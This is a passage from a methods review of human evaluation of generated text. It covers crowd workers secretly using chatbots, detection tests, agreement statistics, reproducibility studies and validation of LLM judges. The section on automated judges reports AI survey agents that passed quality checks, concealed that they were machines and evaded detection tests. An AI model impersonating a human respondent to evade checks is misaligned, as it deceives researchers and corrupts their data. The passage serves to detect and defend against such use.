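| July–August 2025 | Mechanical Turk | Survey with written answers | 84% |
| July–August 2025 | Prolific | Survey with written answers | 8% |
| December 2022–February 2026 | Prolific | All kinds of study | 1% |

The 2025 figures come from *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), which gave the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy to 49 people on Mechanical Turk and 50 on Prolific. It flagged people for suspected AI use if they copied survey text and pasted in outside text, pasted something for every written question, or admitted using AI. These criteria flagged 41 of the Mechanical Turk workers and 4 of the Prolific workers. The method has not been independently confirmed, and some of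 the Mechanical Turk workers may have said yes to AI use without reading the question, but the difference between the platforms is large. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk workers also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some of them worked together or were the same person.

The 1% figure is the most informative for a researcher who uses Prolific today. It comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which matched the Prolific records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly with their ChatGPT histories. A language model then checked whether conversations held during a study had supplied any of the answers. Of 712,930 submissions, 7,100 had visible help from ChatGPT, and the share did not rise over more than three years.

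Most of these people (68%) had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but few used it often. The 21 heaviest users accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The published percentages imply that even this group used it on only about one submission in 18.

About 53% of the AI-assisted submissions, or roughly 0.5% of all submissions, included help with a choice, a rating or an exact answer. Of the assisted submissions, 55% included help with something personal or subjective, such as an attitude, a preference or an evaluation.

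A study of generated text could easily have more AI use than the average study. Assistance was more common in studies that took longer and paid more, as studies comparing long documents do. Sehgal and colleagues also saw only ChatGPT use, and 76.5% of the people who shared their histories used another AI service more than once a month, so they may have missed some AI use. But everyone in the group used ChatGPT every week, which probably raises the figure compared with Prolific as a whole. The researcher can reasonably expect AI use in her study to be closer to 1% than to 33%, but nobody has measured it directly for judges of generated text.

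### Automated judges

A program can also complete a whole study with no person involved. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built one that passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard quality checks. The checks included logic puzzles, instructions to follow and "reverse shibboleths", questions that a machine can answer but almost no person can. The program avoided revealing that it was a machine on the reverse shibboleths.

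That shows what is possible but not how often it happens. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that Westwood had overstated the threat and mixed up different risks. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that had published Westwood's study rejected their reply. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, which Prolific funded, also distinguishes between ability and use. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, that study flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 suppliers, but about 16% of 400 from a thirteenth.

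A team without such ties found more suspicious answers. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried out 12 tests on 211 people who took a survey in person and on several AI agents. Five tests caught the agents without failing many people. One looked at typing, such as unnaturally even rhythm or too few keystrokes for the length of the answer. Another was a reverse shibboleth, and two used hidden instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read. The fifth was reCAPTCHA, Google's bot detector. This is the share of people who failed at least one:

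| Source | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

These failure rates don't measure how many respondents were programs, because a person who pastes an answer from a website can also fail the typing test. The online samples had only 76 to 205 people each, so the difference between Prolific (12 failures in 200) and the people tested in person (5 in 211) could be chance. The gap between the best and worst sources is far too big to be chance.

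The team also asked an expert who knew all the tests to build an agent that could beat them. The agent was never caught, but it took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1, so running such agents for profit made no sense. This protection will weaken if agents get cheaper to run, and a long specialist task that pays $30 already offers a much better return.

### Countermeasures

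The simplest measure is to ask judges not to use AI. None of the 50 Prolific members whom Xu and Malkin asked was flagged, compared with four of the 50 they didn't ask, though a gap of this size could arise by chance about one time in nine. In an experiment with 720 Prolific workers, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that a direct request cut AI use from 27.6% to 24.0%. Adding an obstacle, by showing the text as an image or blocking copy and paste, brought it down to about 16%. But among the summaries that appeared to be human, those by workers who had received the request kept fewer of the important keywords.

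Asking people afterwards whether they used AI misses most of those who did. In the same experiment, only 11 of the 31 most obvious users admitted it. None of Xu and Malkin's Prolific members admitted it, even those whose copying and pasting showed that they had used AI.

Blocking copy and paste can make matters worse on a low-quality platform, where workers may find other ways to avoid the effort. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, 29% of the responses were useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. Another 14% had no keystroke data, probably because the workers had disabled the script that recorded it. At least 27.5% still seemed to involve AI. Veselovsky and colleagues point out that blocking also removes the most useful evidence of AI use.

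Prolific released a check for AI-written text in May 2025 and one for automated respondents in February 2026. Phelim Bradley, its chief executive, wrote that the second was 100% accurate in internal testing and promised researchers double their money back for any AI agent the platform detects. The internal test is weak evidence because it can't show how well the check detects agents built to evade it. The text check covers only open-ended answers, but about half of the assisted submissions involved choices or ratings.

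In Sehgal and colleagues' data, researchers approved 99.6% of submissions made with AI help and 99.7% of the rest. For 60 of the assisted submissions, the instructions had plainly forbidden AI, and researchers paid for all 60. Prolific members therefore have little financial reason to obey a ban on AI.

Researchers who collect only ratings have no typing to analyse. They can ask judges to type a sentence explaining some of their ratings and record the keystrokes, after disclosing this in the consent form. But asking for writing can tempt judges to open a chatbot, and a judge who pastes an explanation may still have chosen the rating unaided. About 40% of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found contained only one exchange with ChatGPT. A pasted explanation is therefore a reason to check the judge's other answers, but it doesn't prove that they came from a machine.

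The same caution applies to payment. Suppose 1% of judges use AI, and the five tests catch all of them but also fail 2.4% of honest judges. Among 1,000 judges, the tests would flag 10 AI users and about 24 honest people, so about 70% of those flagged would be honest. The researcher loses little by removing their ratings, but refusing to pay the honest judges would be unfair. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, regardless of their suspicions.

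Ordinary comprehension questions still help catch people who use AI only for the writing. In Xu and Malkin's study, 67% of the suspected AI users answered one such question correctly, compared with 91% of the others. The leading chatbots all got it right, so the suspected users had probably clicked through the multiple-choice questions without thinking. Screening out fast workers would not have helped, because the suspected users took longer, with a median of about ten minutes against six.

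But a judge who asks a chatbot about every question will usually pass a test with known answers, so a strict qualifying test may favour the people the researcher wants to exclude. One remedy is to monitor typing during the test and then invite the same people back. *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) recommends recruiting widely for a first study and limiting the main one to people who gave good data in the first. This suits Prolific, where a few people account for most of the AI use and probably repeat it.

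### What AI answers do to a comparison

Suppose 60% of people prefer system A's summaries, but chatbots choose A 10% of the time. If 1% of the votes come from chatbots, A's share falls to 59.5%, which hardly matters. If 10% do, it falls to 55%, and the researcher needs about 780 independent votes instead of 194 to detect the preference. If a third do, A gets 43% and B appears to win.

Checking how often judges agree, the usual test of quality, would not reveal the problem, because AI answers can raise agreement. Suppose human judges agree only slightly, with an alpha of 0.1, as often happens with matters of taste. Chatbots given the same pair of summaries nearly always make the same choice, so their alpha is 0.9, and they agree with people no more than people agree with each other. If a third of the verdicts come from chatbots, one pair of judges in nine is a pair of chatbots. Provided each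 system wins about half the votes, overall alpha nearly doubles to about 0.19, even though a third of the verdicts are no longer human opinions.

Evidence from written answers suggests that chatbots give similar responses. Veselovsky and colleagues scored summaries on how alike they were, and the apparently machine-written ones scored 46%, compared with 27% for the others. No one has published the same comparison for ratings of generated text.

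Ratings can shift, though. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues ended their survey by asking how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. People who failed the tests averaged 2.47, and those who passed averaged 1.04. The Mechanical Turk sample averaged 2.33, compared with 0.86 for people tested in person. After the team removed everyone who had failed, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, and the remaining difference was no longer statistically significant.

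Losing human opinions does not always reduce accuracy. Nakamura and colleagues compared crowd workers and 13 language models with three human coders on 14 tasks from political science, such as deciding whether a speech treats climate change as a security threat. The models' average alpha with the coders was 0.33, and the crowd workers' was 0.20. The coders were the researchers themselves, doctoral students who had no training for the tasks and did not discuss hard cases, so they are a reasonable but not expert reference. Half the texts were those on which the models disagreed most, which lowered everyone's scores. None of the texts was machine-written, so the result may not hold for judging summaries or stories.

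If it does hold, a crowd worker who secretly asks a chatbot whether a summary contains a factual error may give a better answer than one who doesn't. But the researcher is then paying for a person and getting a model she could have run herself for a few cents. If she wants to know which summary readers prefer, the chatbot's answer is no use to her, even if it sounds sensible.

Judges who hand the work to chatbots do the most damage when a researcher is using human verdicts to test an LLM judge. Suppose the LLM judge agrees with people 60% of the time and with other chatbots 90% of the time. If chatbots supplied a third of the "human" verdicts, the researcher would measure 70% agreement with people instead of 60%.

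## Checking that the ratings can be trusted

Researchers who check their ratings at all usually start with a measure of agreement such as alpha. Suppose three judges read six summaries and say whether each contains a factual error and whether they enjoyed it. An editor then checks every summary against its article.

| Summary | Factual error? (judges 1, 2, 3) | Editor's finding | Enjoyable? (judges 1, 2, 3) |
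|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no, no, no | no error | yes, no, yes |
| 2 | no, no, no | error | no, yes, no |
| 3 | yes, yes, yes | error | yes, yes, yes |
| 4 | no, no, no | error | no, yes, yes |
| 5 | no, no, no | no error | yes, no, no |
| 6 | yes, yes, yes | error | no, no, yes |

Alpha for factual errors is 1, the highest possible value, even though all three judges missed the errors in summaries 2 and 4. Perhaps none of them opened the articles, and the wrong facts sounded plausible. Alpha for enjoyment is only −0.06, even though none of the judges made a mistake.

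Low agreement can come from carelessness as well as from differences in taste, and the two look the same in the table. The researcher can tell them apart by showing each judge a few texts again some days later. Judges with settled tastes mostly repeat their ratings, so frequent changes suggest carelessness. To find out whether the judges are right about errors, she needs texts whose errors she already knows.

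### The dispute over thresholds

Many researchers set a minimum acceptable alpha. Krippendorff, who devised the measure, suggested 0.8 for firm conclusions and about 0.67 for tentative ones. Others accept 0.6.

In *Rethinking the Agreement in Human Evaluation Tasks* (2018), Amidei, Piwek and Willis objected to pushing judges towards full agreement. They studied judges of machine-written questions and concluded that people differ over language for reasons that no instructions can remove. If researchers keep tightening the guidelines until everyone agrees, they may end up rewarding text that follows the guidelines but sounds less natural. In *ALTRA-TEST* (2026), Omar, Dror and colleagues make a similar point about studies of disagreement, where forcing agreement up can remove the variation they are meant to measure. For other studies, they ask only for an alpha of about 0.2, as a sign that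 judges share some view of the texts.

The objection is strongest for matters of taste. But when judges disagree about whether a summary gives the wrong date, some of them must be wrong, so a low alpha there means that the instructions or the judges need improvement.

The right threshold also depends on what the researcher does with the verdicts. If she publishes a label for each text, low agreement makes many labels unreliable. If she averages several judges, the average is more reliable than any one of them. When alpha for single ratings is α, the reliability of an average of n judges is roughly

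nα / (1 + (n − 1)α)

With α = 0.2, an average of three judges has a reliability of 0.43, and an average of twenty has 0.83.

The researcher can report percentage agreement and alpha for each quality separately, with a margin of error, instead of aiming for a pass mark. Amidei and colleagues later recommended adding a correlation. If one judge scores three texts 5, 4 and 3 and another scores them 4, 3 and 2, they never agree exactly, but their correlation is 1 because they put the texts in the same order. For questions with right answers, the researcher should also report how many known errors the judges found.

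### Averages, majority votes and weighted votes

Averaging suits ratings and preferences, where every judge's opinion counts equally. Its main weakness is that some judges are harsher than others. If a harsh judge rates more of system A's summaries than B's, A's average will be too low, so either the analysis has to adjust for each judge's usual level or every judge has to rate both systems.

A majority vote suits questions with a right answer, but it can do worse than the best judge. Suppose one judge is right 95% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 82% of the time. Giving the first judge more weight would be better, but the researcher rarely knows which judge is best.

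In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate how often each judge is wrong, using only the judges' verdicts. Here is a simplified version. Three judges have each said whether each of 20 summaries contains an error. All three agree on 10 summaries. Judge 1 disagrees with the other two on two summaries, judge 2 on four, and judge 3 on four.

1. Take the majority verdict as the provisional right answer. Judge 1 matches it on 18 of 20 summaries (90%), and judges 2 and 3 match it on 16 each (80%).
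2. Use these accuracies to reconsider each summary. Judge 1's odds of being right are 0.9/0.1, or 9. The odds for judges 2 and 3 are 4 each, which multiply to 16 when they agree. Where judge 1 stands alone, the chance that judge 1 is right is therefore 9/(9 + 16), or 36%.
3. Recalculate each judge's accuracy, counting a verdict with a 36% chance of being right as 0.36 of a correct answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

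| Pass | Judge 1's accuracy | Judges 2 and 3 | Chance that judge 1 is right when alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 80% | 36% |
| Second | 89% | 76% | 45% |
| Third | 90% | 75% | 49% |
| Fourth | 90% | 74% | 52% |
| Final | 95% | 72% | 72% |

On the fourth pass, the method switches to judge 1's verdict on the two summaries where judge 1 disagreed with the others. It rates judge 1 the most reliable because judge 1 agrees with each of the others on 14 summaries, while they agree with each other on only 12. That difference of two summaries could easily be chance, so with this little data the method may give the most weight to the wrong judge.

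The full version estimates a separate error rate for each true answer, so it can identify a judge who misses errors but never marks ones that aren't there. MACE, described earlier as a tool for removing judges, assumes that a judge either knows the answer or answers out of habit, for example by always ticking "no error". If 17 of 20 summaries are accurate, a judge with that habit is right 85% of the time and looks good on a simple count of matches. MACE can attribute those answers to habit and give the judge little weight.

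Both methods assume that judges make their mistakes independently. If judges 1 and 2 never open the articles and judge 3 does, judges 1 and 2 will agree with each other most and get the highest weights. Weighted votes are also a poor choice for questions of taste, because they count an unusual preference as an error.

### How deletion produces agreement

Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) collected five labels per tweet from about 2,500 Mechanical Turk workers for *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?*, a study of how long people stay in the places they tweet from. Workers labeled each stay as under a day, up to 30 days, or longer, or said they couldn't tell. To raise agreement in each batch, the team deleted all the labels of the worker with the lowest MACE score, recalculated alpha, and repeated this until alpha reached 0.6.

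The final average alpha was 0.68, and each tweet kept an average of 2.5 of its five labels. The procedure stops only when alpha is at least 0.6, so the 0.68 partly results from the stopping rule and is not enough on its own to show that people largely agree on this question.

Deleting raters who disagree can produce agreement even from guesses. If five people label the same ten texts by tossing a coin, there is about a 43% chance that at least one pair will match on eight or more texts, which gives an alpha of about 0.6 if both answers are equally common. Deleting the other three people would leave a pair that looks reliable. Such high agreement by chance is very unlikely with 100 texts, but Yu and colleagues' workers gave only about nine labels each for the tweets in the final collection.

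Yu and colleagues also had six language models label the tweets, dropped the two that agreed least with the others, and combined the remaining four. The workers' combined labels matched the models' on only 36% of tweets, below the 46% or so expected by chance given how often each side used each label. Although both panels had been trimmed for consistency, at least one of them was wrong on the other 64%. The team then examined the conflicts, settled some by rule and discarded unclear tweets, so the alpha isn't the only check on the published labels.

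Removing raters who demonstrably didn't read the texts is reasonable, provided the rule doesn't depend on how well they agree with other raters. The researcher should report alpha both before and after the removals.

### Repeating the whole study

Agreement within one panel can't show whether another panel would reach the same conclusion. ReproHum, a project led from Dublin and Aberdeen with about twenty partner institutions, tried to find out by repeating published human evaluations.

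Most of the human evaluations examined in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) could not be repeated. The team found 177 papers from two leading outlets between 2018 and 2022 that mentioned human evaluation and participants. They excluded papers that had no new evaluation, needed specialists such as doctors, or would cost more than $2,000 to repeat. They wrote to the original researchers about the remaining 116 papers, heard back about 45, and got enough information for 20. The usual reason for failure was that a graduate student had moved on and nobody had kept the files.

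In *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) chose six experiments from those papers and found flaws in five, including reporting mistakes, faulty scripts and researchers intervening by hand while an experiment was running. They estimate that 5% of human evaluations can be repeated from public information and about 20% with the original researchers' help. In a random check of 20 more papers, one had both the texts and the judging form available. That is consistent with the 5% estimate, but the sample is too small to confirm it.

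The same team also collected results from earlier repeats by various groups. None preserved the full ranking of systems on every quality it measured. ReproHum then began correcting and standardising each experiment and having two laboratories run it separately.

#### A result that held and one that didn't

*The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports eight of these repeats, covering six experiments. One experiment came from Hosking and Lapata's 2021 study of systems that reword text. Judges saw two outputs and chose the one closer in meaning to the original. A system's score could range from −100 to 100. Each repeat used 120 judges.

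| System | Original | First repeat | Second repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 58 | 57 | 57 |
| Separator | −6 | −3 | 1 |
| Latent BoW | −12 | −9 | −13 |
| DiPS | −39 | −46 | −45 |

All three studies ranked the systems in the same order, and no score moved by more than about seven points. *ReproHum #0744-02* (Arvan and Parde, 2025), the second repeat, got this result even though it had to use a different platform and recruit judges differently.

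The other experiment came from a 2022 paper by Reif and colleagues on systems that rewrite sentences in a different style. Six judges used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how well each rewritten sentence kept the original meaning. The paper showed the scores only as a bar chart, so the team repeating the experiment measured the bars in pixels.

| System | Original | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 90 | 46 |
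| Unsupervised translation | 87 | 73 |
| Augmented zero-shot | 86 | 65 |
| Dual RL | 85 | 68 |
| Human writers | 85 | 75 |
| Zero-shot | 70 | 49 |

With the new judges, only 6 of the 15 pairs of systems kept their order. Five of the nine changes involve the Paraphrase system, which lost 44 points and went from best to worst. The other four were between systems that the original judges had scored within 1.5 points of each other, so their original order meant little. The new judges also scored every system, and the human writers, at least ten points lower.

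The two experiments differ in both the number of judges and the kind of judgment, so we can't attribute the difference in their results to either one alone. Belz and colleagues found that both seemed to matter across 26 sets of repeated studies from 2023 to 2025. They measured how much scores varied between studies as a percentage of the average score, where under 10% is good and over 30% is poor. The variation averaged 16% when judges compared texts side by side and 23% when they rated each text directly. With seven or more judges, it was under 23% in all but one case.

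The exception was a count of contradicted facts, which had a spread of 85, while the same study's count of supported facts had a spread of 12. The measure probably exaggerates the problem for rare errors, since going from one error per text to two is a small change but doubles the score. It can also make a sound result look mediocre. When a study of questions for children's stories was repeated, scores dropped by roughly half a point to a point on a five-point scale, giving a spread of 26, but the three systems kept their order.

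Results from tiny panels were unstable even on factual questions. In a 2022 study, two judges checked scientific definitions for errors and could look things up online. Both judges found an error in 16%, 33% and 67% of the definitions from three systems. With two new judges, the figures were 57%, 51% and 54%, so the clear ranking disappeared. At least one judge found an error in 38%, 52% and 86% of the definitions with the first pair, and in 78% for all three systems with the second.

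Well-chosen panels can give similar results on different platforms. *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025) reports video quality tests run five times each on Mechanical Turk and Prolific, with new participants every time. Average scores for individual clips correlated at 0.94 between the two platforms. But Prolific participants gave significantly lower scores to videos that froze, so changing platforms can affect ratings of one kind of fault and not others. Nobody has published a test this thorough for generated text.

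### Records that outlast a platform

The Human Evaluation Datasheet is meant to let other researchers compare or repeat a study. Its second version (Shimorina and Belz, 2022, *The Human Evaluation Datasheet*) has 29 questions about the experiment and 17 more for each quality that judges assess, so a study of coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance would need 97 answers.

The form covers the systems, the sample of texts, the judges, the design and the ethics review. For each quality rated, it asks for the name and definition shown to judges, the exact wording of the question, the possible answers and the method of combining them. It also asks whether the judges agreed with one another and with their own earlier ratings.

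Users of the first version of the form found it mostly straightforward but time-consuming. It helps later researchers most, so people have little reason to fill it in unless a conference requires it. Mei and colleagues add that researchers complete such forms themselves and that reviewers seldom check them. Researchers benefit more if they fill in the form before the study starts, because it makes them settle details such as the exclusion rule in advance.

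A researcher who fills in a form about her study should also keep the files. The ReproHum team sometimes couldn't find out which texts the judges had seen, even after long exchanges with the original researchers. The files should include the texts, the instructions, a working copy or screenshots of every page, and the raw verdicts with a code for each judge, including judges she removed. She should also record the order of presentation, the dates, the pay and the time people took, and keep the analysis script. All of this should go in a public archive rather than stay in a platform account or on a student's laptop.

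Recruitment needs particular care because some conditions lose their meaning when a platform closes. The video researchers imitated their Mechanical Turk filter on Prolific by requiring 98% approval and 500 past submissions. The thresholds match, but the two platforms award approval differently. A qualifying test is easier to reuse, because a new panel can take the same test and the researcher can compare the scores. With twenty or thirty of the original texts and all their verdicts, a later team could also check whether its judges are harsher than the original ones before scoring anything new.

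### People as the yardstick for LLM judges

When two human studies disagree, researchers can compare both with ratings from a language model. The ReproNLP organisers did this in 2025 for three experiments whose repeats had produced different results. For the scientific definitions, the models' ratings gave 25%, 35% and 85%, close to the original study. For the style-transfer systems, they gave the Paraphrase system 66, about halfway between the two human scores, which did not show which study was right. Belz and colleagues present this as a sanity check and add that a panel that disagrees may have been a statistical outlier without being careless. The check assumes that the models can judge the texts, which researchers normally establish by comparing the models' ratings with people's.

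Omar and colleagues' AltRA-Test makes that comparison by testing whether a model can replace one member of a human panel without making the panel noticeably less consistent. It needs at least three human verdicts on each text, but the same people don't have to judge every text.

1. Draw a random sample of the texts, with repeats allowed, and pick three human verdicts for each. Calculate alpha.
2. In each set of three, replace one verdict with the model's. Calculate alpha again.
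3. Allow a small loss, equal to 10% of the human disagreement. If human alpha is 0.40, the disagreement is 0.60 and the allowance is 0.06, so the mixed panel has to stay above 0.34.
4. Repeat this 300 times. The model passes if the mixed panel stays within the allowance in at least 95% of the repeats.

Omar and colleagues found that about 100 texts are often enough and that panels of three make the best use of the verdicts. In their simulations, when a model was better than the human judges, the test accepted it 88% of the time with 100 texts, 94% with 150 and 98% with 200. Those simulations drew on six verdicts per text. Studies with fewer verdicts, or with yes-or-no questions, need more texts, so a researcher with three verdicts per summary would be safer with 200 texts than with 100.

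They then tried 18 models on 20 datasets, which included images, sound and video as well as text. With a standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 cases. Using the best of up to five prompting methods for each model raised the number to 95, though some of that gain may be luck, since more attempts give a model more chances to pass. A researcher who tries several prompts should confirm the best one on new texts. Results also varied greatly by dataset. On one about loneliness, human alpha was 0.90, and replacing one person with a model lowered it to 0.61 at best.

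One image dataset had known correct answers, which allowed a direct check. Of the nine model-prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

A model that passes a comparison with human raters resembles those raters, including their mistakes. A model that rated summaries the way SummEval's crowd workers did could pass a comparison with them and still be useless for finding the better system. The human panel therefore needs to be checked for correctness first.

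The test also doesn't track which judge gave which verdict. Omar and colleagues found that it worked about equally well however many texts each simulated judge labelled. But judges' identities mattered when Pandita and colleagues ran simulations with real ratings. They recommend more judges per text, which matters most when a few people supply most of the verdicts.

The test may not apply to reader preferences. Omar and colleagues advise against using it when human alpha is below 0.2, because a model that answers at random can start to pass once alpha falls below about 0.1. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs had an alpha below 0.2. A researcher who wants a model to predict which summaries readers like could instead check whether the model ranks several systems in the same order as a large panel does. That takes many more human judgments than three verdicts on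 each of 100 texts.
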